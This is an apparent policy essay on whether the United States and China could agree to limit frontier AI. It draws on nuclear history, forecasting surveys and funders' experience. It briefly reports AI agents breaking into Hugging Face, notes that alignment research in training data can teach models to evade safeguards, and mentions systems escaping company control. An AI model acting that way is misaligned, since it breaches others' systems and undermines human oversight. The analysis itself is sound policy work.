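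American officials were also too confident in their lead. Two senior science advisers had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but one later war plan assumed that the American monopoly would probably last until 1956. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Trump showed similar confidence when he said that a country in the lead shouldn't "open it up", but the American lead in AI is far shorter than its nuclear lead was.

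### Could other terms have worked?

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better drafting would have saved the Baruch Plan. Baruch spent much of his effort on abolishing the Security Council veto, which had little strategic importance because other countries could go to war against a violator whatever the Council decided. The more serious obstacles were mistrust, disagreement over the order of the steps, and inspections that would have revealed Soviet targets for American bombers.

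They think international control would have needed a very different history. For example, the Soviet Union might have accepted a junior role, perhaps under another leader if Stalin had died in 1945. The United States and the Soviet Union might have had fewer quarrels over Europe and Asia, or their leaders might have worried much more about an arms race. Equal military power would also have made a balanced bargain easier to find.

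That last possibility is the most encouraging for AI. Both countries already have advanced AI companies, so under an agreement both could take the same step on the same day. No such step existed in 1946, because only the United States had bombs to give up. American and Chinese officials also know far more about each other than American and Soviet officials did then.

Other differences make AI harder to limit. Hiroshima had shown what nuclear weapons could do, whereas the worst dangers of AI are still partly theoretical. A country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can reliably retaliate, but nobody knows of a similar point at which more capable AI stops being useful. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that the nuclear case is only one example, and that historians know much less about the Soviet side.

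The episode is still a reason not to assume that today's refusals are permanent. Within a year of Hiroshima, the United States officially adopted a plan to put the most dangerous nuclear plants under international ownership. Fear of the bomb, the recent war and well-organised scientists all helped build support for it. That support faded almost as quickly, which strengthens the case for drafting terms before they are needed.

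### What middle powers can do

Middle powers are countries with real influence but no prospect of dominating AI, such as Germany, Japan or Brazil. They can make it easier for the United States and China to negotiate. Weisiger notes that when other states press for talks, neither rival has to look eager by proposing them. A group of middle powers could draft equal terms and present them to both governments at the same time. He warns that such pressure is unlikely to move a government that wants no deal at all.

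They also control things the leading powers need. Dutch machines and Korean memory chips are essential to the AI supply chain, and the European Union can set conditions for companies that sell there. But using that leverage against the United States would hurt countries that rely on it for protection and technology. In June 2026, 34 countries joined an American statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI, according to Tanner and colleagues. Germany joined the American-led Pax Silica group that month and endorsed the call for mandatory safety tests in September.

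An easier contribution is to connect the two sides' technical work. In July a Chinese government research academy invited organisations around the world to pool their methods for testing AI models. Institutes from Singapore or Canada could take part, run the same tests with the Western network and publish any differences in the results.

Middle powers can also obstruct an agreement. Britain and especially France took offence when Byrnes negotiated directly with Moscow in late 1945. A small first agreement is probably easier to reach, but allies who learn of it from the news may not help enforce it.

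### What would show that a government had moved

Another statement about human control would be very weak evidence that the government would accept limits. The following changes would be stronger evidence, because each would require the government to give something up or commit to terms that others could test.

| Change | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Trump backs a law that lets the government stop a dangerous training run | The United States accepts limits on its own companies |
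| Washington offers to relax some chip controls in return for inspections | It would trade part of its advantage for a deal |
| China extends its rules to powerful models that companies use only internally | Its concern goes beyond what the public sees |
| China lets foreign experts test monitoring devices in a working data centre | It would accept some loss of secrecy |
| Either government publishes a specific limit it would accept if the other did | It wants limits on condition that they are mutual |
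| Either government rejects an equal, checkable offer and makes no counter-offer | It probably doesn't want limits |

The leaders' meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December is an early chance to take the smallest of these steps, which is to appoint officials with authority to discuss limits as well as incidents. These officials could explore terms privately, so neither president would have to look eager in public.

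## How much difference could one intervention make?

Even if Washington and Beijing appointed officials to discuss limits, a donor or campaigner would still have to choose what to support. Hardly anyone has estimated all three parts of leverage for a coordination tool (the risk, the share of it the tool would remove, and the added chance of adoption), and the best attempt is about nuclear weapons.

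### The nuclear survey

For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), Williams, Karger and colleagues surveyed 110 experts on nuclear policy and 41 "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate prediction records. The Forecasting Research Institute and Open Nuclear Network, which works to reduce nuclear risk, ran the study jointly. The first survey, in spring 2024, covered dangers, and the second, that summer, covered policies. The median participant spent nine hours on the two surveys.

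Williams and colleagues asked participants how likely a nuclear catastrophe was by 2045, defining a catastrophe as nuclear weapons killing more than 10 million people within five years. They then asked about a crisis communications network, a secure line that would let the leaders of all nuclear-armed states talk in pairs or together. Participants estimated how much the network itself would lower the risk, ignoring what its creation might reveal about relations between the countries. They also estimated how likely the network was to be adopted, with and without a $500 million grant to a nonprofit promoting it.

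| Median estimate | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe by 2045 | 5% | 1% |
| Cut in that risk if the network existed | 25% | 15% |
| Chance of adoption without the grant | 15% | 10% |
| Chance of adoption with the grant | 25% | 18% |

Multiplying the three parts of leverage gives the risk that the grant would remove:

Experts: 5% × 25% × 10 percentage points = 0.125 percentage points

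Superforecasters: 1% × 15% × 8 percentage points = 0.012 percentage points

If a catastrophe killed the minimum of 10 million people, the grant would avert 12,500 expected deaths by the experts' estimates and 1,200 by the superforecasters'. The cost per death averted would be about $40,000 or $420,000, respectively. An average catastrophe would probably kill far more than the minimum. If it killed 100 million people, both costs would fall by a factor of ten.

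Most of the tenfold disagreement comes from the baseline risk in the first line of the table. The experts' figure is five times as high there, but only about 1.7 times as high for the network's effect and 1.25 times as high for what the money adds. Past accuracy doesn't settle whose baseline to use. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters with specialists on 38 questions from an earlier study and found the two groups about equally accurate. Those questions had answers within three years, so they are also a limited test of skill at predicting rare disasters decades ahead.

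### Why multiplying medians is only illustrative

The expert with the median estimate of the risk may not have the median estimate of how much the network would cut it, so multiplying the two medians may not give the median cut. Suppose three experts put the risk at 1, 5 and 20 per cent, and think the network would cut it by 50, 10 and 25 per cent respectively. The medians are 5 and 25 per cent, which multiply to a cut of 1.25 percentage points. But multiplying each expert's two estimates gives cuts of 0.5, 0.5 and 5 points, so the median cut is 0.5 points.

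The real survey has the same problem. Multiplying the experts' medians implies that the network would remove 1.25 points of risk if it existed, but the median of their individual answers was 0.85. The median expert also thought the grant would multiply the chance of adoption by 1.4, which would raise it from 15 per cent to 21 per cent, not 25.

| Method | Cost per expected death averted, experts | Cost per expected death averted, superforecasters |
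|---|---|---|
| Multiply the medians | $40,000 | $420,000 |
| Use the median cut in percentage points | $59,000 | $625,000 |
| Also use the median multiplier for the grant | $98,000 | $1.7 million |

Even the last row mixes different people's answers. A proper calculation would multiply each participant's own three numbers before combining the results. It would also have to handle wide disagreement among the experts. A quarter thought the network would remove no more than 0.02 points of risk, and another quarter thought it would remove at least 4.4. A donor who averaged the answers would get a much higher value than one who used the median, because a few very worried experts would dominate the average.

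The question about money is also less useful to most donors, who don't have $500 million, because the answers don't show what $5 million would achieve. A small grant might fund a few good meetings that achieve most of what the larger sum would, or it might achieve nothing because no government takes the project seriously.

### Which nuclear policies looked best

The same rough calculation works for other policies in the survey. In each cell, the experts' figure comes first.

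| Policy | Cut in risk | Points the grant adds to the chance of adoption | Cost per expected death averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | 25% / 15% | 10 / 8 | $40,000 / $420,000 |
| "Failsafe reviews", in which each nuclear state looks for ways it might launch by mistake | 20% / 10% | 15 / 3 | $33,000 / $1.7 million |
| Joint limits on risky AI in nuclear command systems | 20% / 7% | 10 / 3 | $50,000 / $2.4 million |
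| All nuclear states ratify the complete test ban | 10% / 5% | 3.5 / 2 | $290,000 / $5 million |
| Treaty to stop making material for bombs | 9% / 3% | 1.5 / 4 | $740,000 / $4.2 million |

The two treaties ranked last for both groups. Participants expected them to reduce the risk less than the other interventions, and the experts also thought money would do little to change governments' minds about them. This supports preferring modest tools to these two treaties, but not to treaties in general. Neither would remove existing weapons, so they are poor comparisons for a treaty that stopped the most dangerous AI projects.

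Experts and superforecasters rank the best policies differently. Failsafe reviews are slightly more cost-effective than the network on the experts' estimates, but the network is about four times as cost-effective as the reviews on the superforecasters'. No participant whose answers Williams and colleagues analysed thought the network would increase the risk, but 8 per cent of experts and 11 per cent of superforecasters thought it would be dangerous to end the American president's sole authority to order a nuclear launch. So for some nuclear policies, too, it is uncertain whether they would reduce or increase risk.

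Participants also considered the effect of governments adopting that change and the five policies in the table together. The median expert expected the risk to fall by half, and the median superforecaster by 42 per cent. If the six policies worked independently, the experts' separate estimates would combine to a cut of about 65 per cent, which suggests they expected the policies' effects to overlap somewhat. Williams and colleagues think governments are very unlikely to adopt all six.

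Summits between adversaries didn't change the median forecast. This question was different because participants could take into account what a summit would reveal about relations between the countries. Leaders sometimes meet because relations are improving and sometimes because a crisis is getting worse, so the result doesn't prove that summits are useless. Other political events changed the forecast much more. The median expert saw a 25 per cent chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and would more than double their forecast of catastrophe if it did.

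### Disagreement about escalation

A crisis line is supposed to stop a conflict from getting worse, so its value depends on how conflicts escalate. In *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025) tested how far specialists agree about this. At three workshops for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, 36 participants, including nuclear specialists, country experts and forecasters, considered imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Each crisis began with 25 deaths in 2029. Participants estimated the chance that it would escalate through five further stages: 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert, nuclear use in the region, American nuclear use, and a nuclear strike on an American state.

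In one China scenario, participants' numbers implied chances for the final stage that ranged from about one in 11 to roughly one in 10²¹. Moderate disagreements about each step grow quickly when there are several steps. A 10 per cent chance of escalation at each of five steps gives an overall chance of one in 100,000, while a 1 per cent chance at each gives one in 10 billion. Participants' areas of expertise did not explain the differences.

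Kwong and colleagues also calculated which step, if made less likely by a given amount, would most reduce the risk of all-out war. The rankings were fairly similar across the workshops, so people who disagree about the total risk may still agree on which steps to work on. The highest-ranked steps mostly came late in a conflict, after somebody had used a nuclear weapon. But when the organisers asked participants for a practical way to make their own highest-ranked step less likely, participants often struggled to name one.

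Preventing nuclear alerts early in a crisis looked more promising. Based on the participants' numbers, if a rival put its nuclear forces on alert, there was a 40 to 45 per cent chance that it would do so before 100 people had died. Governments can also study several such alerts from the past, whereas there has never been a nuclear exchange to study.

### Forecasts about AI agreements

Forecasts for AI usually cover one or two parts of leverage. In 2023, the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a two-day workshop for about 20 forecasters and AI specialists. On average, five or six people answered each question. Larger groups have since answered similar questions on the platform. One Metaculus (2024) question covers any treaty signed by the United States and China that controls or monitors AI development. Another Metaculus question, with 144 forecasters, covers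 an agreement to limit AI development.

| Event | Date of forecast | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| US–China treaty requiring openness about large training runs, by 2030 | 2023 | 16% |
| US–China treaty that controls or monitors AI development, by 2030 | July 2025 | 19% |
| US–China agreement to limit frontier AI development, before 2029 | June 2026 | 9% |

The three forecasts use different deadlines and definitions, so they can't show whether optimism has fallen. All three were made before the two governments agreed on an incident channel in September 2026, although that channel doesn't limit development.

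Forecasters can both underestimate and overestimate the chance of a policy change. Participants in the 2023 workshop gave only a 15 per cent chance that the United States would require developers to report large training runs by 2026, but President Biden's executive order required it later that year. They also gave a 10 per cent chance that the country would limit training compute by 2025, rising to 30 per cent if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first, but it imposed no such limits.

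That threefold rise supports preparing for a crisis, but it came from only a few people. The nuclear participants were less confident that a shock would help. About 15 per cent would lower their forecast of catastrophe after an accidental nuclear explosion, mostly because it might prompt reforms, while about half of the experts would raise theirs.

Workshop participants also estimated the effects of policies, including restrictions on models' access to their own programming interfaces. They put the chance that AI agents would improve the software around them in a self-reinforcing cycle at 90 per cent without these restrictions and 67 per cent with them. They put the chance that such restrictions would be in place by 2027 at 7 per cent. Nobody estimated how much a campaign could raise that 7 per cent, so the leverage calculation is missing its last part.

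Research on biological weapons gives a better estimate of what safeguards might do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters on the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.25 per cent if AI let half of non-experts make a live influenza virus, and falling back to 0.4 per cent if AI models were also protected against misuse and screening of synthetic DNA orders were mandatory. The two safeguards would therefore undo about nine-tenths of the increase, a much larger effect than experts expected from the nuclear network. But the estimate assumes that companies and governments have already adopted both.

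### How large is the AI risk?

The size of the danger is at least as uncertain for AI as for nuclear weapons. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, between 2025 and 2030. They thought practical measures would help, but still put several risks at 10 per cent or more even with those measures in place.

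The experts surveyed in May and June 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* were much less worried about the next few years. Their median answers imply roughly a 15 per cent chance by 2031 of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion. Eighteen independent risks of 10 per cent each would give an 85 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe. The risks overlap, so the combined chance would be lower, but the two panels' estimates still differ widely.

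The second panel also considered a disaster in which AI kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2050 at 1 per cent if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 5 per cent if it is rapid. The experts were comparing two possible worlds, so the difference does not necessarily show how much a treaty that slows AI down would reduce the risk. A world where progress is slow because the technology is difficult may be safer than one where a treaty holds it back and some developers cheat.

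Suppose, generously, that a treaty would remove all four points. Ten per cent of humanity is about 820 million people, so a $500 million campaign would match the experts' figure of $40,000 per death for the nuclear network if it raised the treaty's chance of adoption by only 0.04 percentage points. No survey could detect a change that small. If the campaign instead caused a backlash that lowered the chance by the same amount, it would do as much expected harm, and nobody could detect that either.

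### What doesn't carry over from nuclear weapons

The estimated 25 per cent cut from the nuclear network applies to nuclear war, which a misunderstanding between leaders could start. An AI incident channel might prevent a similar misunderstanding after a cyberattack, but it would do little about a company that loses control of a system in its own data centre. The adoption figures don't transfer to AI either, because Washington and Beijing have already agreed in principle on an AI channel. A donor would need to know how much a donation could improve the chance that the channel works.

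AI may also leave less time to act. The nuclear estimates cover two decades, long enough to benefit from a network that takes several years to build. If the greatest danger from AI comes within a few years, a tool adopted three years from now might come too late for most of it. Forecasters have already underestimated how fast AI would improve. Most participants in the biological study expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030, but an OpenAI model did so by April 2025.

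*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* raises the more basic objection that there is no set of comparable past events from which to estimate the risk of human extinction caused by AI. An insurer, by contrast, can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. Nuclear forecasters have a weaker version of this problem, because they can study decades of crises and false alarms even though no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war. Someone who accepts the objection can still compare tools by how much they would improve a specific step, for example by shortening the time it takes to confirm that an intrusion was an accident.

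Researchers could use the nuclear study's method for AI channels. They could ask the same people how large the danger a channel addresses is, how much of it a working channel would remove, and how much grants of $1 million, $10 million and $500 million would help. They could also collect evidence before asking. In a later biological study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasts moved closer together after participants saw results from a laboratory trial and one another's answers. A rehearsal in which American and Chinese officials traced a simulated AI intrusion could provide similar evidence about an incident channel, for a small fraction of $500 million.

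## Why high-leverage interventions are hard to identify

Better surveys and rehearsals would give donors better estimates, but the main difficulties would remain. Achieving a goal may do harm. A few people with strong interests make the most important decisions. Disasters are too rare to learn from, success has too many possible causes, and an effort can easily come too early or too late.

### When success might do harm

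Sign uncertainty is uncertainty about whether an intervention would do good or harm. Muehlhauser, who led AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, a large American funder renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gave examples in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020). Stricter AI regulation in the United States and Europe might prevent a catastrophe, or it might shift development to countries that take fewer precautions. Faster AI progress could make countries richer and readier to cooperate, or leave less time for safety work.

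Suppose a $1 million campaign will do 100 units of good if its goal turns out to be wise and 100 units of harm if it doesn't. If the chance of harm is 40 per cent, the expected benefit is

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20

| Chance that the campaign helps | What happens otherwise | Expected benefit | Cost per unit of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | – | 100 | $10,000 |
| 60% | Nothing | 60 | About $17,000 |
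| 60% | Equal harm | 20 | $50,000 |
| 50% | Equal harm | 0 | No benefit at any price |

The 40 per cent chance of harm cuts the campaign's expected value to a fifth, whereas the same chance of achieving nothing would cut it only to three-fifths. A funder that requires a minimum return on its money may therefore turn down a campaign that would probably help.

Finding out first whether the campaign would help or do harm can be worth more than the campaign itself. If a study could show this for certain, the funder would pay for the campaign only if it was going to help, and the expected benefit would rise from 20 to 60. A study that was right 80 per cent of the time would raise it to 40. A study that was right only 60 per cent of the time would not raise it at all, because the funder would do no better by following the result than by ignoring it. Studies of questions as broad as whether regulation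 drives AI development abroad may not be much more accurate than that.

Experts also change their minds about whether an intervention helps or harms. Caleb Watney, who joined Coefficient Giving in 2026 as head of public policy, recalls in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* that two or three years ago most safety researchers wanted developers to train models on alignment research, so that the models would understand what people wanted from them. The emerging view is the opposite, because the same research can teach models to evade safeguards. An international standard that had required the earlier practice would now require developers to do something that many experts consider dangerous.

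In 2017 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, made a disputed $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, partly to gain influence over its approach to safety. OpenAI went on to help start the commercial AI race. One reader's comment on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a hiring appeal that Coefficient Giving's AI team published in May 2026, says the grant looks "fairly terrible" in hindsight. The grant's effect is still hard to judge because it is unclear what OpenAI would have done without the money.

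### Few decision-makers and rare disasters

Whether the United States and China limit AI depends mostly on two presidents, their close advisers and the heads of a few companies. These people already hear from investors, generals and voters, so one more argument seldom changes much. Efforts to persuade them also tend to be all or nothing. Half-persuading a president may achieve nothing, whereas a vaccination campaign that reaches half as many children still does roughly half the good.

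Sometimes the obstacle is inattention, which is easier to overcome. Watney estimates that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would need about $84 million a year to do everything President Trump's own AI plan asks of it, and blames its lack of money largely on inertia and low political interest. A small outside effort is more likely to fix that than to change Trump's mind about international regulation.

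Funders also get very little feedback. A charity that distributes mosquito nets can compare malaria rates in places with and without them, but a charity that tries to prevent an AI catastrophe can see only that one hasn't happened yet. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1 per cent a year, and a programme halves it if it works. The chance of 20 safe years is then 82 per cent if the programme doesn't work and 90 per cent if it does. After 20 safe years, someone who initially thought the programme had a 50 per cent chance of working should raise that only to about 53 per cent.

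Grantmakers can measure success by proxies that are easy to count, such as meetings with officials, citations or amended bills, but these may have little to do with safety. An organisation that arranges 50 meetings about an incident channel may have less effect than one that arranges a single meeting with the right official.

When something good does happen, it is hard to tell what caused it. The United States and China agreed on a crisis line for AI in September 2026. Before that, researchers had proposed such lines, donors had supported unofficial talks between experts from the two countries, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer. Perhaps the two governments would have reached the same agreement without any of this. But if all three were necessary, then each made the difference, and a donor who credited each with the whole agreement would count one crisis line three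 times.

### Too early, then too late

Collingridge's dilemma is a problem of timing that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can easily change how it develops but doesn't know enough about the harm to justify doing so. By the time the harm is obvious, people depend on the technology, and controlling it has become slow and expensive.

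For example, governments could have started a register of AI chips ten years ago, when there were few to count, but hardly anyone could have explained why they should. The reasons are much clearer now, but inspectors would have to start with millions of chips that nobody has checked.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that the tension between knowledge and control is deeper than Collingridge suggested, and cites other scholars who put more emphasis on uncertainty. AI is evidence for that view, because it can become hard to control before people understand its risks. Companies and armies already depend on AI, while experts still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Waiting longer may make AI harder to control without settling the disagreement.

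Timing also affects what individuals should do. In 2021 Muehlhauser guessed that if the decisive years for AI came before 2100, they would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060. He suggested that people who were unsure which policies to support could spend years building skills and credibility, then use them once the right policies became clearer. That advice made sense for most of the range, but if the decisive years are starting now, people who took it have had only about five years to prepare.

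### What one funder found

In 2020 Muehlhauser had no fixed list of goals to support because his view of each goal's likely effects kept changing. Open Philanthropy funded research into which goals were worth pursuing, training and career advice, and work on a few goals that looked fairly safe, such as better methods for ensuring that AI systems are reliable.

A year later, the programme was still struggling to find enough good grants. Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other experienced people in the field, and they agreed on very little, not even on whether slower AI progress would make a catastrophe less likely. There may have been less consensus than a few years before. Few researchers shared the funder's concern with the very long term, and it was hard to design useful projects for those who didn't.

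Open Philanthropy then commissioned a survey from the think tank Rethink Priorities. In October and November 2022, Rethink Priorities contacted 229 people it considered knowledgeable about the subject, and 107 replied. The survey covered 53 "intermediate goals", which are more specific than reducing the risk of AI accidents but broader than any single project. Rethink Priorities asks readers to follow a policy on sharing the results, which limits their use in public debate. The survey is also dated, because it ended around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, long before governments had AI safety institutes or an incident channel to improve.

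In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger recalls that a shortage of talent and strategic clarity held back its early work on AI. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published later in 2026, names staff time as the main limit now. The funder's spending on technical AI safety, security and training grew from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion this year. According to the May hiring appeal, philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety within several years but have very few advisers to help them choose projects.

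Some readers doubted this explanation. One named five organisations that could use another $10 million and wondered how money could be left unspent. Someone on the funder's side replied that some organisations would do good with more money, but too little good to meet the funder's standard, and that others were waiting for someone to assess them. A project that is likely to help can therefore still go unfunded.

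Despite this growth, Coefficient Giving still faces sign uncertainty. Berger writes that it has no single theory of how to make AI go well, so it spreads its money across work that seems useful in many possible futures. In its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, Coefficient Giving was still asking for research to improve strategic clarity. It has since moved staff towards finding gaps and recruiting people to fill them.

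The largest grants it has described this year also mostly fund work outside the disputed questions. They include $160 million for a new alignment research organisation, more than $70 million for the technical laboratory Redwood Research and $68 million for Epoch AI's data and forecasts. None of this work depends on whether the United States and China should sign a treaty. The hiring appeal does include technology for verifying agreements in its list of projects that still need founders, and according to Coefficient Giving, Muehlhauser's team now has international policy in its name. So the funder sees work to do on coordination, but its billion dollars is mostly evidence of optimism about other work.

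Berger also writes in the letter that many of the funder's most important grantees didn't look promising at first. In 2019 the funder gave $250,000 to a student side project that trained people for careers in AI safety, starting with a group of five. The programme, now called MATS, takes around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. This is a reason for funders to be humble about predicting which projects will succeed, and to make many small grants rather than wait for one that is obviously good, although people remember successful grants better than failed ones.

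### The Nunn–Lugar programme

Private money has helped reduce a catastrophic risk before. When the Soviet Union began to break up in 1991, it had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons and over 600 tonnes of material for making them. The Nunn–Lugar Act let the United States pay to secure and dismantle weapons there. By 2013, the programme had helped dismantle or eliminate more than 7,600 warheads and 926 intercontinental missiles. Muehlhauser cites it as proof that governing a technology can have very large effects, but does not suggest that AI poses similar dangers.

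Foundations had prepared for years. The Carnegie Corporation began a programme on avoiding nuclear war in 1983, and it and the MacArthur Foundation both supported arms control research. Carnegie then requested a committee of experts on reducing the nuclear danger and funded a task force on proliferation through the Brookings Institution (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 2012).

After a failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, Senator Sam Nunn met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and came home convinced that the United States had to help. Nunn and Representative Les Aspin proposed using defence money to do so. The White House gave them little support, opponents saw the plan as foreign aid, and they had to withdraw it. Some senators told Nunn they couldn't explain it to voters in a one-minute sound bite.

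Nunn tried again with a Republican, Senator Richard Lugar. Ashton Carter of Harvard briefed the two men on the task force's report about nuclear weapons in a disintegrating Soviet Union, then a larger group of senators on 21 November. Senators also heard from visiting Russians, according to NTI (2012), a nonprofit that Nunn co-founded. The Senate approved the measure 86 to 8. President George H. W. Bush signed it two weeks later, and the Soviet Union collapsed two weeks after that.

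The first attempt provides a rough comparison for judging how much of this the foundations caused, because it contained many of the same provisions and failed only a few weeks earlier. But in *Nunn-Lugar Report*, a study of the foundations' influence, Soskis (2013) points out that Nunn was worried about Soviet weapons before he saw the research. Lugar's support had also made the bill bipartisan, and according to one account, the Soviet visitors deserve most of the credit for conveying the urgency. Soskis concludes that a similar law might have passed without the foundations, but almost certainly later.

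If their work brought the law forward by six months, the foundations can claim credit for roughly 2 per cent of a programme that lasted more than 20 years. But those six months included the collapse itself, so they may have been much more dangerous than average. Depending on how much more dangerous they were, the grants could have been anywhere from a modest success to one of the best uses of private money in history.

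Some critics argued that even this programme did more harm than good. The Cato Institute's *Nunn-Lugar Act* called it a wasteful and dangerous illusion. Critics commonly worried that if the Americans paid to dismantle old missiles, Russia could spend more of its own money on new ones. Most later assessments were very favourable, but that was harder to predict when Congress first set aside $400 million.

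### The Pugwash scientists

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs had a slower and less certain influence. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting. The group then met regularly and gave scientists from both sides a way to talk when their governments barely did.

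In 1962 American and Soviet participants suggested monitoring underground nuclear tests with sealed automatic instruments, which would reduce the need for foreign inspectors. Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to President Kennedy that December. It was a useful compromise on secrecy, but the two governments still couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow, so the 1963 ban didn't cover underground tests.

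They may have had more effect on missile defence. At a Pugwash meeting in 1964, American scientists argued that defences would encourage the other side to build more missiles. Many Soviet participants disagreed, because defending a city seemed obviously good. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still held that view when he met President Johnson in 1967. Five years later, the two countries signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defences. Soviet scientists had taken the American argument home, but their government also doubted the cost and quality of its own system and feared that American technology would pull ahead.

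Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. The prize shows that the committee admired its work, but not that the work made much difference. In the early years, some Western officials suspected, with some reason, that the meetings mainly helped Soviet propaganda, because the Soviet government controlled who could attend. Anyone who funds talks between American and Chinese AI researchers faces similar doubts, and may also have to wait eight years for a result.

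### What could anyone have known beforehand?

In 1983, Carnegie's staff couldn't have predicted the law that their grants would later help pass. They knew the danger was large and that experts who understood it would probably be useful. By the autumn of 1991, a funder could have known much more.

| Question | Nuclear danger, 1983 | Soviet weapons, autumn 1991 | Limits on frontier AI, December 2026 |
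|---|---|---|---|
| How large is the danger? | Very large | Very large and urgent | Experts disagree widely |
| Would success help? | There was no specific goal yet | Very probably | Experts disagree |
| Who has to agree? | Nobody knew | Congress, the president and a Soviet government that wanted help | The United States and China |
| When will they decide? | Nobody knew | Within months | Nobody knows |

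The situation with AI looks more like that of 1983 than 1991, except that decisions may come much sooner. A donor now can reasonably pay for expertise and relationships without knowing what they will lead to. But many other donors have funded experts on problems that never led to anything like the Nunn–Lugar Act, so we can't tell from the two success stories how often the approach works.

Nunn–Lugar offered the Soviet side money for something its officials already wanted, which suggests looking for AI measures that help each government with a problem it has recognised. The closest equivalents include reporting intrusions, protecting models from theft and keeping AI out of nuclear command, all of which require much less of governments than limits on AI development.

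### Measures that help under many views

One way to deal with this uncertainty is to avoid measures whose value depends on a disputed theory. In *What would actually reduce AI risk* (2026), Todd looks for measures that would help, or at least do little harm, according to many views, then favours those that receive too little attention. The resulting list includes outside testing of models, better security at AI companies, emergency plans, preparation for an international slowdown, and talks between Chinese and Western researchers.

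This approach works well for choices such as monitoring wastewater for new viruses, which hardly anyone thinks would make AI more dangerous. It is less reliable for coordination. Todd suggests that middle powers build up their AI industries, perhaps including a frontier company, so they can pressure the United States. But in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, adding a competitor usually makes disaster more likely. Better security can stop terrorists from stealing a model, but it can also help one company get so far ahead that nobody can restrain it.

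Todd looks for agreement among people he respects, who may share the same mistakes. They may also agree most easily on measures that change little, just as governments most easily keep promises that require little of them. Suppose one measure would do 10 units of good on every view, while the campaign in the earlier example has an expected value of 20. Someone who trusts the 60 per cent estimate should choose the campaign, even though the first measure is safer. Preferring the safer measure makes sense mainly for someone who doubts that estimate, as most people in this field probably should. Todd acknowledges that any intervention could easily make things worse.

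### Buying options and information

A second reply is to put off the hard choices while making it easier to act later. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes that governments avoid strict AI rules for now but spend heavily on the ability to regulate. They would recruit experts, set up secure testing and create flexible legal powers. This takes years, so a government that waits for clear evidence of danger would start too late. The proposal responds directly to Collingridge's dilemma, because governments would build the means of control before anyone knows exactly how to use them.

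Collingridge recommended something similar. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* lists keeping several technical options open and preventing any one technology from becoming too entrenched among his remedies. He also recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes people could correct. Many small units usually leave more choices than a few large ones. With AI, many small data centres would make society less dependent on any one of them, but they would also make verification harder, because inspectors could monitor a few giant ones much more easily.

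Options can also expire. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may stop being enough if transformative AI is close and the dangers are already appearing. A testing agency that needs three years to hire its staff won't help much if AI automates AI research next year. Meanwhile, companies keep building data centres and finding customers, so stopping becomes more expensive each year, even if governments are better prepared to do it.

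Improving governments' ability to regulate could also do either good or harm. A chip register could help governments enforce a slowdown, or help one of them seize chips for its own race. Winter and Bullock argue that even a 95 per cent chance of wasting the money would be acceptable, given a 5 per cent chance of some improvement in a change as large as the Industrial Revolution. That is true if the money has no effect in the other 95 per cent of cases. If the measure also has a 5 per cent chance of doing equal harm, its expected value is zero or less, however large the stakes are. Winter and Bullock do tell governments to be wary of counterproductive measures, but such measures are hard to recognise.

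Information is more likely to be worth gathering when someone can say in advance how it would change a decision. For example, rehearsing an AI intrusion might show whether to improve domestic reporting before spending more on the channel with China. Another general report on AI risk is less likely to change what anyone does. By 2021, several people, including Muehlhauser, had tried to find out which broad goals were worth pursuing, but their work had not clearly improved the field's understanding.

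### Building political support

Some campaigners think the field already has enough ideas but too few people working to get them adopted. One campaigner estimated that about three people research American AI governance for every one who advocates for it. Many proposals have nobody to turn them into legislation or persuade politicians to vote for them. On this view, funders keep paying for research partly because they are researchers themselves.

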